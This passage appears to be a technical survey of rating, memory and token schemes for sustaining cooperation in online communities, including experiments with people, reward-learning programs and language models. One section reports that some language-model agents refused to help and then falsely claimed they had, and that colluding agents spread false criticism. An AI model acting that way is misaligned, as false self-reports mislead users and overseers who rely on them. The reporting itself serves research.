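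Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 folk theorem punishes the offender instead of everyone. Mailath and Olszewski (2008) set out the standard version in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*:

1. The group follows an agreed pattern of play.
2. If one player departs from it, the others hold that player's payoff down as far as they can for a fixed number of periods.
3. The group then moves to a new permanent pattern in which the offender earns less than before, and less than that same player would earn in the pattern that follows anyone else's offence.
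4. Anyone who breaks the rules during steps 2 or 3 becomes the new offender, and the process starts again at step 2.

Step 3 is there because punishing can hurt the punisher. A player who doesn't punish when required becomes the offender and ends up in a worse permanent pattern than one who does. In the gift-giving game, serving lowers the server's own payoff, so refusing an offender doesn't hurt the server and a designer can leave step 3 out.

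Abreu's 1988 penal codes reduce such schemes to a short list of paths. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2011) describe them in *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem* as having n + 1 paths for n players, one for normal play and one to punish each player. If a single player deviates, from normal play or from a punishment, that player's punishment path starts from the beginning. The punishment depends on who deviated, not on what they did. Without errors, this doesn't lower anyone's payoff, because nobody ever has to carry out the punishment.

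### How few states they need

These schemes can depend on the whole history, but they use very little of it. Each can be written as an automaton, which has a set of states, an action for each state and a rule for moving between states. Grim trigger needs two states, "nobody has deviated" and "somebody has". The four steps above need one state for normal play, one for each player's permanent pattern, and one for each period of each player's punishment. With 1,000 members and punishments of five periods, that makes 6,001 states, however long the game has lasted.

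Kalai and Stanford (1988) proved in *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games* that strategies with finitely many states can approximate every payoff reachable in an equilibrium that holds after every possible history. They measure a strategy's complexity by the number of different plans it can leave a player with, which equals the number of states in the smallest automaton that can carry it out. They also equate it with the size of the smallest information system needed to run the strategy, which is what a platform operator has to pay for.

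Choosing between a rating and a history means deciding which facts the state should keep. The 6,001 states above suit the example community poorly because each can record at most one offender. With one report in five wrong, about 200 of the 1,000 members receive a bad report every period, and the scheme ignores simultaneous deviations. A rating protocol stores one small state per member, so it can punish 180 people at once.

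Wolitzky reports a theorem, proved with Sugaya, that explains why the state must include separate information about each member. Suppose N members receive a public signal of K binary digits each period, and everyone's behaviour is a little noisy. If (1 − δ)N/K is large, the average member has at most a weak incentive to resist temptation in any equilibrium. In the example community, (1 − δ)N is 280. If the operator published only a site-wide service score of ten binary digits, the ratio would be 28. With one digit per member, it would be 0.28. The theorem gives no cut-off for a particular community, but it suggests that a detailed statistic about the group is a poor substitute for a crude one about each member.

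### Remembering a state and remembering a window

A platform could also limit memory by keeping the last few periods in full and deleting the rest, but this is often worse than using a finite rating. Grim trigger has only two states, yet it can react to a defection no matter how long ago it happened, which no fixed window allows.

Barlo and colleagues give an example in which two players take turns helping each other and stop forever if anyone misses a turn. Suppose they remember only the last M periods, and a missed turn, followed only by correct ones, is about to drop out of memory. Under the plan, both should refuse. But if the player whose turn it is helps once more, the remembered record will look perfect and cooperation will resume, so that player helps. If the plan takes this into account, the same temptation appears one period earlier, and so on until no punishment is left.

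Barlo and colleagues solve the problem with signal sequences, distinctive runs of actions that players repeat from time to time to show which path they are on. A finite window is then enough to approximate any payoff in the folk theorem, provided players are patient and see each other's actions perfectly. Mailath and Olszewski instead have players use their actions on fixed dates to announce whether cooperation or punishment comes next. They also favor short memories because strict equilibria that depend on a bounded stretch of the past survive when players' observations of events begin to differ slightly, while strict equilibria with unbounded memory usually don't.

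Noise weakens the case for finite windows. Both papers cite work by Cole and Kocherlakota on a prisoner's dilemma with noisy public signals. For some parameters, if the players must all act the same way after every history of signals, universal defection is the only equilibrium with a finite window, however patient they are. With unbounded memory, they can sustain some cooperation.

A less detailed record can sustain cooperation better than a more detailed one, as in a credit market studied by Bhaskar and Thomas and described by Wolitzky. Lenders decide whether to lend, and borrowers then decide whether to repay. If lenders see a borrower's last T periods in full, they have no reason to turn away someone whose only default was exactly T periods ago, because that default is about to drop off the record. A T-period record therefore works like one of T − 1 periods, then T − 2, and so on until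 lending collapses. If lenders learn only whether the borrower defaulted at some point in the last T periods, they can't tell which defaults are about to expire, and lending survives. The argument assumes that equilibria have to withstand small private differences in payoffs.

### Folk theorems with labels

Several theorems show that labels lose little or nothing when players are patient and the labels reflect what people really did. They differ in their other assumptions:

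| Work | Who meets whom | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, 1995 | Random pairs from an infinite population | A weaker equilibrium, which need not hold after every history |
| Kandori, 1992 | Random pairs from two finite groups | Everyone in a group earns the same; some restrictions on the game |
| Dal Bó, 2007 | Random pairs from one finite population | None on the game if bystanders may suffer punishment too |
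| Hasker, 2007 | Any rule, including players choosing their partners | Players can decline to interact; no two groups have equivalent interests |

Hasker (2007), in *Social norms and choice*, writes out Kandori's construction for a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 4 while the partner loses 2. Each player has a status of 0, 1 or 2, where 0 is clean, and the rules are as follows:

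1. Everyone starts at status 0.
2. A player cooperates with a partner at status 0 and defects on a partner at status 1 or 2, whatever the player's own status.
3. A player who breaks rule 2 moves to status 2.
4. A player who follows rule 2 moves one step towards 0.

A guilty player who meets a clean one must therefore cooperate while the partner defects, and earns −2. Suppose everyone else is clean and a clean player considers defecting. Defecting gains the player 2 today but loses 4 in each of the next two periods, when the player earns −2 instead of 2. This deters anyone with a discount factor above about 0.37.

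The player who is hardest to motivate is one who has just reached status 2. Defecting raises this player's payoff today from −2 to 0. The next period brings −2 either way, since an obedient player will still be at status 1. The payoffs differ only in the period after that, when the obedient player earns 2 and the disobedient one −2. Obeying is therefore best if 4δ² ≥ 2, which requires δ of at least 0.71. Two statuses would have been enough for this game, since a single period of punishment works if 4δ ≥ 2, or δ is at least 0.5. Kandori's extra status is useful in games where one period of punishment is too mild.

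The example community has already used this construction. Under rule 2, servers help only clients with the best rating, and under rule 3, a bad report sends an agent to the worst. With three ratings, this protocol passed the incentive test but produced welfare of only 6.21 out of 9, because false reports kept 31 per cent of members below the top rating. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns what members could achieve with accurate ratings, when nobody is ever punished.

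Hasker also shows that the construction fails when players choose their partners. A clean player earns 4 from a guilty partner and 2 from a clean one, which makes guilty partners more attractive. In his counterexample, three of four players have just deviated, and the least guilty choose first. A guilty player facing the one clean player does better by deviating again, because she will then be paired with another guilty player next period instead of the clean one. The best two-rating protocol for the example community could have a similar problem. Its servers rated 0 must help everyone, so clients rated 0 would all go to them if the platform allowed it. Hasker repairs the construction by forgiving an earlier offender who meets someone with a more recent offence.

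Dal Bó counts T + 1 labels for a punishment of T periods, one for each number of periods remaining and one for players in good standing. If the community instead forgives each punished player with a fixed probability every period, two labels are enough, and the probability determines how severe the punishment is. In his version for arbitrary games, a deviation flags both partners in the encounter, and the flag can pass to people they meet later. A platform with noisy reports should avoid this, because one false report would punish several innocent members.

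### What a finite rating gives up

The most visible loss with a finite rating is the ability to support unequal outcomes. Dal Bó describes a society of ten with one member in the high caste, three in the middle and six at the bottom. The high-caste member always defects. Everyone else cooperates with their own caste and those above it, and defects on those below. The average payoffs are 4 for the high caste, 3 for the middle and 2/3 for the bottom. A protocol that starts everyone at the same rating and applies the same table to all cannot produce these unequal payoffs, because everyone has the same prospects on arrival.

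However, we can learn little about memory from this. Dal Bó's labels sustain the caste society because the players also know each other's rank, and a second label that never changes would be enough to show rank. An operator might even want such a label, perhaps to exempt moderators from serving. If a tenth of the example community were exempt and reports were accurate, the exempt members would each earn 9 per period and everyone else 8.

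A rating can also lose the ability to fit the punishment to the offence, which matters when errors cause punishments to be carried out. Suppose half the requests in the example community cost the server 1 and the other half cost 4, and each is worth 10 to the client. A single punishment has to deter refusals of the high-cost requests, so all servers must refuse clients rated 0, and welfare is 6.15 out of a possible 7.5. If the platform instead lowers a rating after only a quarter of the bad reports on low-cost requests, the incentive to serve is 1.14 for low-cost requests and 4.57 for high-cost ones, which still exceeds the cost in each case, and welfare rises to 6.60. The platform must know what kind of request each report concerns, but it needs no additional ratings or history.

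When reports are accurate, members who are too impatient for the two-rating protocol are too impatient for any scheme with full service, including one that uses full histories. Any member can secure a payoff of 0 by never serving, so no scheme can punish a refusal with a lower payoff. An obedient member of a community with full service expects b − c in every later period, so refusing is unprofitable only if c ≤ δ(b − c)/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b. The two-rating protocol already works at exactly this limit. When reports contain errors, a longer memory can raise the highest cost that the protocol supports. The staying rule raised it from 4.32 to 4.95 while still using only two ratings.

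### A partner's past actions without the context

In Takahashi (2010), *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, each player sees the partner's whole list of past actions and nothing else, so nobody can tell whether a past defection was an offence or a punishment. Takahashi shows that cooperation is still possible in the prisoner's dilemma if players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every history. According to Celiktemur's (2011) slides for *Micro Theory Reading Group*, this works for any gain from defecting and any loss from being defected on, whereas strict incentives need the loss to exceed the gain.

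In the two-sided version of the running example, helping always costs 1, so a partner's last recorded action is enough. Everyone helps a partner who helped last time, according to the record. If the record shows a refusal, they refuse with a probability that makes the expected loss from refusing equal to the cost it saves. This probability is c/(δb), or about 14 per cent, when records are accurate. When one record in five is wrong, the scheme has the same 23 per cent chance of punishment and the same welfare of 8.57 as generous scoring.

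The scheme's conditions are easy to satisfy because players are indifferent, but that indifference also makes it fragile. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, shows that Takahashi's result fails if looking up a partner's record has any cost. A player who is indifferent whatever the record contains has no reason to incur that cost, and once nobody looks, nobody has a reason to help. Awaya restores cooperation by letting partners talk before they act.

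Rating protocols with strict incentives don't have this weakness. Under the best two-rating protocol for the example community, a server rated 1 that skipped the lookup and served everyone would make a mistake with 18 per cent of clients. With each mistake it would lose 1 by providing the service and 3.62 in expected future payoff. Seeing the client's rating is therefore worth 0.83 per request to the server.

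### Keeping no records

Contagion, the spreading defection that Kandori studied, needs no record-keeper, but it is too slow for the example community. With 1,000 members, the number of refusers roughly doubles each period at first and passes 600 only after ten periods, when payoffs are discounted to less than 4 per cent of their present value at δ = 0.72. A member who refuses everyone from today onwards saves 3.6 in present value and loses at most about 1.9 from others' refusals in return, so the threat fails even if nobody refuses by accident. In a community of 100, the loss would be about 5.3, so the threat would work as long as there were no accidental refusals.

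Patience would solve this problem, because the time refusals take to spread grows only with the logarithm of the population, but it would not help against a persistent defector. Ahn and Suominen, citing Ellison, note that a single "insane" player who never cooperates can destroy the good equilibrium for everyone. In the example community, one such member would set off a collapse within about a dozen periods. Under the two-rating protocol, the same member would lower average welfare by about 0.01.

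Contagion also relies on victims wanting to pass the harm on. They do in the gift-giving game, where refusing saves money. *Enforcing social norms* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2019) analyses a market where they don't. Sellers choose high or low effort, and buyers choose an expensive or a cheap product. The expensive product is worth 2 to the buyer if effort was high and −1 if it was low, while the cheap one is worth 1 or 0 respectively. Suppose one of ten sellers cheats a buyer in the first period. Next period the buyer will probably meet an honest seller, so the expensive product is worth 1.7 to her on average and the cheap one 0.9. She therefore keeps buying the expensive product, so the punishment never starts.

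Deb and González-Díaz repair the scheme with an opening phase in which cheated buyers wait before they react. By the end of that phase, a cheated buyer believes that the cheat has been active since the start and has reached almost every other buyer. She therefore expects everyone to switch at once, and switching is best for her too. The construction works for patient players, but the two phases have to be long enough to produce the right beliefs, so it is hard to check whether it works for a particular community.

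### Tokens as a form of memory

Money can partly replace a record of past behavior. In *Money Is Memory* (1998), Narayana Kocherlakota showed that any allocation of goods people can achieve with money is also achievable if they know the full histories of everyone they have dealt with, directly or indirectly. The reverse does not always hold, so money can at best match the full history.

Xu, Zame and van der Schaar (2012) design a token system in *Token Economy for Online Exchange Systems*. A client pays one worthless token for each service, and the server can spend it later. In every robust equilibrium, agents serve only while they hold fewer than some threshold of K tokens. Requests fail when the client has no tokens or the server already has K. The best supply is K/2 tokens per agent, which makes every holding from 0 to K equally common. A fraction 1/(K + 1) of clients then cannot pay,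 and the same fraction of servers will not serve.

By their definition of efficiency, the share of meetings that end in service is therefore (1 − 1/(K + 1))². The extended abstract gives 1 − 1/(K + 1)², which contradicts its own upper bound. With K = 2 and one token per person, the printed formula gives 89 per cent, above the bound of 67 per cent. The correct figure is 44 per cent.

The running example falls under that case. Suppose each agent is a client or a server with equal probability each period, with b = 10, c = 1 and δ = 0.72, and newcomers take over the tokens of those who leave. An agent with one token values a second at 1.46 and will serve to get it. An agent with two tokens values a third at 0.67, which is less than the cost of serving, so agents stop serving once they hold K = 2 tokens. Welfare is 44 per cent of the maximum, or 4.0 on the scale where full service gives 9.

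If payment happens automatically on delivery, a token system works without reports of behaviour, so false reports can't harm it. Members can also remain anonymous. However, an honest member can run out of tokens through bad luck, and members stop serving once they hold a threshold number of tokens. Xu and colleagues show that patient agents will support higher thresholds, and that efficiency can then approach 100 per cent. An operator who issues the wrong number of tokens misses this gain, however patient the agents are.

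### A mark that never disappears

Wolitzky proves a folk theorem using records that are either good or bad, and bad records are permanent. That works in his proof because nobody gets a bad record in equilibrium. To compare this unforgiving rule with a forgiving one, suppose the example community adopts it in a protocol where members in good standing serve only each other and the rest neither give nor receive service.

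Each period, a tenth of the members are new, and 72 per cent of those in good standing stay and avoid a false report. The share in good standing therefore settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.72), or about 36 per cent. Service happens only when two members in good standing meet, which is 12.8 per cent of matches, and welfare is about 1.15. The forgiving two-rating protocol gives 7.67 with the same members and reports.

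The unforgiving rule passes the incentive test. Good standing is worth 7.58 in total and bad standing nothing, so the incentive is 0.432 × 7.58 = 3.28 against a service cost of 1. Nobody disobeys, but false reports leave nearly two thirds of the members in bad standing. The permanent mark is also a weaker deterrent, because good standing is worth less when few people are left to serve you. It can support a service cost of at most 2.67, compared with 4.32 when all servers refuse clients rated 0 and every mark can be corrected.

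Rare errors do almost as much damage. If one report in 20 were wrong, the permanent mark would give welfare of 4.28. If one in 100 were wrong, it would give 7.57, still less than the forgiving protocol gives when one in five is wrong.

The comparison strongly supports letting marks expire when reports contain errors, but it does not count against using the full history, because the best full-history scheme would forgive too. It could copy the protocol in which a public draw decides when servers refuse clients rated 0. That protocol gives 8.63 when refusals are as rare as the incentive test allows, so the best full-history scheme gives at least as much, but it could not reach 9, because some requests must go unanswered if refusals are to have consequences. The full history could therefore improve on two ratings and a public draw by less than 0.37 per member per period, or about 4 per cent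 of the maximum. Part of that gap could be closed only if the operator made each member a separate promise about future treatment, then updated and honoured it.

### Comparing the options

The table shows each scheme applied to the example community of 1,000 members. The token figures use the matching described above, and the scheme based on a partner's last action uses the two-sided version of the game.

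| Scheme | Memory needed | Information needed | Welfare, accurate reports | Welfare, one report in five wrong | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ratings, forgiving | One of two labels per member | Reports and both partners' ratings | 9 | 7.67 | One rating gap, one comparison |
| Two ratings with a public draw | The same | The same, plus the draw each period | 9 | 8.63 | The same |
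| Permanent mark | The same | Reports and both partners' standing | 9 | 1.15 | One comparison |
| Partner's last action, with indifference | Last action of each member | Reports of actions only | 9 | 8.57 | One equation, but it must hold exactly |
| Contagion | Whether a member has ever met a refusal | Own experience only | 0 (members refuse) | 0 | Hard: depends on how refusals spread |
| Tokens | Each member's holding, 0 to 2 | Proof of payment | 4.0 | 4.0 | A few linear equations |
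| Best full-history scheme | Up to the whole public history | All reports about everyone | 9 | 8.63 or more, below 9 | No finite list of cases to check |

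## Testing a protocol with people, learning programs and language models

The figures so far are for agents who know the rules, can calculate the benefit of obeying them and expect others to obey. Such agents have no reason to stop cooperating once they have started, but they may never start, because universal refusal is also an equilibrium. The incentive test also doesn't show how people or programs will react to a rating. Researchers have tested reputation systems on people in laboratories, programs that learn from rewards, and language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots.

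### People and the context of a refusal

In a laboratory helping game, a donor decides whether to give up some money so that a recipient gains more, and partners keep changing. Bolton and colleagues compared three versions in 2005. As Tateishi and Imada describe the experiment, donors in the first version knew nothing about their recipient. In the second, they learned what the recipient had done as a donor. In the third, they also learned how the person the recipient had helped or refused had behaved before, which helps distinguish a justified refusal from an unjustified one. Cooperation was highest in the third version, and people who had refused a bad recipient got more help than people who had refused a good one.

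Other experiments found less interest in context, including the one by Ule and colleagues, which charged a small fee for it. Swakman and colleagues also charged a fee. Their participants used context when the recipient had refused somebody, and were more willing to help if the person refused was bad. Okada and colleagues found that people who saw a record of helping cooperated whatever the context. In the main exception, a study by Mashima and Takahashi, participants called it more generous to help a bad recipient than a good one, but preferred to cooperate with donors who had helped the good one.

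People seem to want context mainly when they see a refusal. That fits the standing rule better than stern judging, which lowers a server's rating for helping a client rated 0. Many users would probably see that as a penalty for kindness. Users will find standing easier to accept, and it also gives the example community higher welfare.

Judgements also depend on group membership. Tateishi and Imada sorted their participants into two groups by their taste in paintings, then had each of them rate donors in 16 scenarios. A good recipient had donated in all of the last five rounds, and a bad one in none. When a donor had helped, the recipient's record affected the rating more if donor and recipient both belonged to the participant's own group. Participants also considered the recipient's record when outsiders were involved, but the same conduct could earn a different rating depending on the group.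 A platform avoids this if its computers apply the update rule and users only report what happened.

Milinski and colleagues found no sign that people used context. They suggested that using it may take too much memory, since a judge has to keep track of many people's dealings with each other. A stored rating removes that burden. The experiments were harder for participants than a rating protocol would be, because they gave participants facts about past encounters and left the judging to them. A protocol also needs people to refuse when the table recommends it, and the experiments provide less evidence about that.

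### Users who keep revising their strategy

A protocol also has to work when users change their strategies. *Strategic Learning and Robust Protocol Design for Online Communities with Selfish Users*, by two members of the UCLA group, models such users with ratings from 0 to 3, where any bad report resets a rating to 0. Users rated below a threshold h must serve everyone, and the rest serve only clients rated h or higher. This rule extends FF/DF to more ratings.

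Each period, the platform announces how many users hold each rating. Each user then has some chance of revising its strategy. A user who revises picks the strategy with the highest expected long-run payoff, believing that users rated above 0 will probably obey and users rated 0 will probably refuse everybody.

Revision never leads a user to serve more than the protocol asks, so adaptation can lower welfare but can't raise it. As errors become very rare, users end up either obeying the protocol and holding the top rating, or serving nobody and staying at 0. All users end up with the top rating if δ exceeds c/b and the threshold h is low enough. If h is too high, users at the bottom give up, as they did in the five-rating protocol, where it took a long time to regain a good rating.

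The simulations with 1,000 users gave less clear results. When one report in 20 was wrong, about 90 per cent of users held the top rating after 60 million periods, and the other 10 per cent held a 0. When one report in five was wrong, as in the example community, the ratings were still oscillating after 100 million periods. The example community has an easier task, because its benefit of 10 rewards service far more than the benefit of 3 used in most of these runs.

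In one version, users started out trusting everyone and updated their beliefs from their own encounters. They reached the same outcome as before, but it took 70 million periods with 500 users and 90 million with 1,000. At one request per minute, 70 million periods last 133 years. A designer can use the result to predict which way a community will drift, but the starting point will matter more in practice. An operator should launch with good ratings and clear instructions instead of waiting for users to discover cooperation.

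Two further simulations covered communities whose members differ. In separate communities, 72 per cent of patient users (discount factor 0.6) and 18 per cent of impatient users (0.3) ended at the top rating. When 1,000 of each shared a community, the figures were 66 and 40 per cent. The impatient users had more reason to earn a good rating when more of their partners would honour it, and their gain outweighed the patient users' loss.

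In the other simulation, the benefit of service varied around its average. Welfare fell because a protocol designed for the average benefit left no margin for drops in the benefit. A threshold of 2 performed better than a threshold of 1 because it gave users with the top rating more to lose.

### Programs that learn from rewards

Users in that model know the rules and can calculate. Reinforcement-learning programs do neither at first, and learn by trying actions and adjusting to the rewards they receive. In 2021, Anastassacos and colleagues gave such programs public reputation labels in a helping game. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient*, cooperation emerged only when some agents had a fixed strategy or the learning process included an extra reward. Several later systems also changed the rewards, for instance by scaling them according to the agent's reputation.

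The delay between an action and its effect makes learning difficult. Suppose Ann refuses Ben a service, Ben reports it, and Carla later refuses Ann because of Ann's rating. Ann's program gains from refusing Ben but later misses a service, and it has to connect the two events among many unrelated encounters. Standard methods estimate this connection from samples of past rewards, and often end up choosing the same action in every situation.

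*The Reciprocity Gradient* instead calculates the connection between Ann's action and her later reward. It multiplies three effects: how much the report depends on her action, how much her rating depends on the report, and how much Carla's service depends on that rating. The incentive of 4.32 under DF/DF is a product of the same kind. The full calculation also adds the effects of longer routes, in which Ann's behaviour changes one agent's rating and, through that rating, another agent's.

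The learner can't see the other agents' rules, so it fits a model of each one to their past encounters and uses these models to compute the effects. It isn't told what a report means and has to learn that a high signal is favorable to the agent it describes.

In the main experiment, the learner faced one agent that always defected and another whose generosity rose with both its own reputation and its partner's. The learner had to learn whom to help and what to report. It earned 99 per cent of the full-cooperation benchmark, while the standard methods learned constant policies. The two standard methods shown in detail settled on almost never helping.

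When no pair met twice, as in a large online community, the learner's result fell to 79 per cent. The learner still used reputation to choose whom to help, but it came to file the same report whatever the donor had done. This matches the weakness described in the previous section, that clients gain little from their own reports. Designers who expect learning programs to join shouldn't assume that these programs will file informative reports unprompted.

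These experiments put one learner among agents with fixed rules, so they test whether following a reputation system is a best response when others already follow it. They show that a newcomer can learn such a system, but not that a whole population of learners would invent one.

The learner may be most useful to a designer for finding loopholes in a protocol. In a prisoner's dilemma against two agents that followed stern judging, it also learned to exploit partners in good standing to get the highest payoff in the game. A designer can find such loopholes by calculating an incentive test when there are only two ratings, but a program that searches for profitable disobedience may find cases the designer forgot to check when there are five ratings, several kinds of request and a plan that changes from period to period.

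Against many of the standard reputation rules, a learner does best by treating everyone the same, so a good score is weak evidence that it uses ratings. The test community needs enough badly rated clients that a learner scores worse by serving everyone than by using the ratings.

### Language models that gossip

Language models already have ideas about reputation from their training text. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models can sustain cooperation through written gossip, without ratings. Nine copies of a model played a helping game with a benefit of 5, a cost of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99. The instructions described each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and the game as continuing indefinitely.

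After each encounter, the recipient chose a tone, from praise to harsh criticism, and wrote a message of up to 150 words about the donor. All agents could read every earlier message. No pair met twice, so a run had 36 encounters. Each agent decided four times whether to help.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. In one version the agents knew that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning. In the other they had no agreed meaning. The table shows how often donors helped:

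| Model | No gossip | Free text | Digit, agreed meaning | Digit, no agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 56% | 3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 36% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 100% | 87% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 81% | 10% |
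| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 47% | 26% |
| Average | 6% | 86% | 77% | 43% |

The clearest result is that it helps when agents agree on what a signal means. Without that agreement, agents running on o4-mini reasoned that they couldn't rely on anyone to reward a good signal, and mostly refused to cooperate. A rating protocol establishes the meaning by publishing its table.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that digits can't fully replace natural language, because four models helped less with digits even when the digits' meaning was agreed. But none of the four drops is large enough to rule out chance, and the other four models did as well or slightly better with digits. Each figure averages five runs that differed a lot. The largest drop was Qwen's, from 69 to 36 per cent, and the standard errors of those two figures are 24 and 14 points.

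The digit version wasn't a rating protocol either, because the agents saw a list of separate signals with no rule for combining them and no recommendation about what to do. A fair comparison would give each agent its partner's current rating and the table, neither of which the agents had in this experiment.

### Models that cooperate for the wrong reasons

A high cooperation rate doesn't show that a protocol works unless the agents respond to incentives. Zhu and colleagues tested whether they do by lowering the discount factor to 0.1, below the c/b of 0.2, so that cooperation wasn't worthwhile. The reasoning version of DeepSeek stopped helping, and o4-mini helped 1 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o mini still helped every time. GPT-4o mini also helped 96 per cent of the time when it knew which round would be the last, although self-interested agents should then refuse throughout.

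A platform that tested its rules on GPT-4o mini would therefore see nearly full cooperation whatever the rules were. Any trial with language models needs a control condition in which cooperating isn't in the agents' interest. If the agents cooperate there too, the trial provides no evidence about the protocol.

Results also depended on the wording of the instructions. With free-text gossip, the agents' instructions normally explained how to check an equilibrium. When Zhu and colleagues removed this explanation, LLaMA's cooperation fell from 94 to 58 per cent and Gemini's rose from 60 to 91 per cent. When they removed the step in which agents reflect on past encounters, Kimi and Qwen stopped helping altogether. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, so an operator should repeat such trials whenever its members change models.

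The gossip restrained bad actors. When one agent always refused to help and wrote nothing, the others helped it less and less as complaints accumulated. In another test, two agents always refused to help, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the pair because they compared the messages with their own experience.

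Letting donors describe their own actions reduced cooperation more. LLaMA's cooperation fell from 94 to 15 per cent, Kimi's from 73 to 22, and Qwen's from 69 to 0, as donors often refused to help and then claimed they had. The reasoning version of DeepSeek and o4-mini hardly changed. A protocol that accepts reports only from clients prevents donors from making these false reports.

### What an operator can check

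Free text can explain a refusal, describe a case the designer didn't foresee, and work among agents who have agreed on nothing beforehand. But using it means giving up most of the checks described in earlier sections.

When a rating has a finite number of possible values, the operator can recompute every member's rating from the reports and show a member why it fell. The designer can list the possible strategies, calculate the gain from disobeying and predict welfare. None of this works for free text, because the possible messages cannot be listed and each reader decides what a message implies. Members can read the same log and judge it differently, so the disagreement that troubles communities with private opinions can return.

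Errors are also harder to measure. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when he had refused. In another, a Qwen agent condemned a donor who had helped, and it advised everyone to withhold cooperation until he changed. A rating protocol would treat each case as one false report with a known effect. The Qwen agent also proposed how long the punishment should last, which a rating protocol sets in advance for everyone.

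Reading the log also takes effort. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a growing public log won't fit into every agent's instructions, and suggest retrieving only the messages about the current partner. In the example community, a member has served nine earlier requests on average, so a server might have to read up to 1,350 words before answering one small request, compared with one digit under the two-rating protocol.

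A protocol could let clients write what they like but update ratings using only their answer to one question, whether the server fulfilled the request. The text would be available for appeals and for spotting fraud. It would not affect ratings unless somebody reviewed it, so the incentive calculations would still hold.

### Groups, and language models as judges

When an encounter involves more than two agents, a server can't simply look up its client's rating. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied groups of three in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*. Each member can pay 1 into a pot, which is multiplied by a factor R and divided equally among all three, regardless of who paid. With R = 2, each member earns 1 if all three pay. If only two pay, they earn 0.33 each and the third earns 1.33.

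Wei and colleagues tested all 262,144 combinations of an update rule and a strategy with good and bad labels. When R = 2 and each type of error occurred 2 per cent of the time, 656 combinations sustained cooperation and resisted every rare alternative strategy. When R fell to 1.1, 128 remained, and these also had the highest payoffs.

All 128 share a principle that Wei and colleagues call "all good, help; one bad, halt". Members help when both of the others are good. If exactly one of the others is bad, a good member withholds help and stays good. In pairs, the principle reduces to the features that the leading eight share.

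Members halt even when only one of the other two is bad and the other is innocent, because free riders are rare at first and each usually meets two good members. If the group halted only when both of the others were bad, a lone free rider would collect 1.33 almost every time. The response to two bad partners hardly affects stability, because members seldom face them.

Larger groups can also get stuck with mostly bad ratings. In the pairwise version of the model, the share of good ratings returns to the same level from any starting point. In groups of three, 12 of the 128 combinations have a second stable state in which nearly everybody has a bad rating, and a community slides into it if its share of good ratings falls below a tipping point. In these cases, members with bad ratings have difficulty recovering when few others have good ones.

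The trap appeared when false bad ratings were far more common than false good ones. In the case that Wei and colleagues examined most closely, it did not appear at ratios up to about 20 to 1. An operator who corrects every undeserved good rating but ignores undeserved bad ones therefore makes recovery harder.

Wei and colleagues also asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as the judge. Each model was given a member's action and everyone's ratings, and approved or disapproved of the action 50 times per case. With only the basic facts, both models mostly approved of paying and disapproved of withholding, much as image scoring does. When the instructions explained the value of justified punishment, the models approved of withholding more often, mainly when both other members had bad ratings. When only one did, they approved of withholding in a minority of cases.

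A protocol can fail if the judge doesn't approve of punishment often enough. Suppose the example community uses DF/DF, and a model decides the ratings. The model approves of all help, and approves of refusing a client rated 0 with probability q. A server that refuses such a client saves 1 unit of payoff but loses 4.32 × (1 − q) in expected future payoff, so servers will refuse only if q is at least 0.77. Below that, the protocol no longer sustains cooperation, as happened with the first-order record.

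Stronger models have since replaced both of those judges and might do better, but the operator doesn't need to test them, because a table with eight entries can make the judgement without error. A language model is more useful one step earlier, for example in deciding from a conversation whether a server delivered what the client requested. Its mistakes there are report errors, which the protocol already allows for.

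### A test list

These results suggest four tests before launch, which are most informative when a designer compares several versions of the same protocol. The table compares versions of the example community's two-rating protocol with FF/DF, in which servers rated 1 refuse clients rated 0. The platform applies this rule either in every period or in randomly drawn periods, and recommends serving everyone in the rest. Each limit is the largest whole percentage at which members still do better by obeying, with everything else unchanged.

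| | Every period | Half of periods | 30% of periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare if everyone obeys | 7.67 | 8.34 | 8.60 |
| Incentive (must be at least 1) | 3.62 | 1.81 | 1.09 |
| Members who never serve | 78% | 48% | 8% |
| Members who serve everyone | 74% | 45% | 8% |
| Reports that are wrong | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Members replaced each period | 78% | 54% | 18% |

1. **Best responses.** Calculate the best strategy for one agent when the others obey, and again when many of them don't. If the protocol applies in every period, obeying pays as soon as 22 per cent of the others obey, so a community can recover from a poor start. With the 30 per cent draw, 92 per cent must obey first. For protocols too large to check by hand, train a learning program to look for profitable disobedience.

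2. **A few persistent defectors.** Add members who never serve and compare their earnings with everyone else's. If 5 per cent never serve, they earn 4.16 per period when the protocol applies every period, and obedient members earn 7.27. With the 30 per cent draw the figures are 7.84 and 8.13. Obeying is still better, but a user who learns from experience could easily miss a difference of 0.29. Run the same test with members who serve everyone, as GPT-4o mini did, because each of them weakens the punishment. About 8 per cent of either kind is enough to break the 30 per cent draw.

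3. **A rise in errors.** Raise the error rate until the protocol fails, then compare that limit with the rate found by checking a sample of transactions. The 30 per cent draw fails when the rate rises from 20 to 22 per cent. Test a fall in errors as well, since the three-rating protocol described earlier fails when reports become more accurate.

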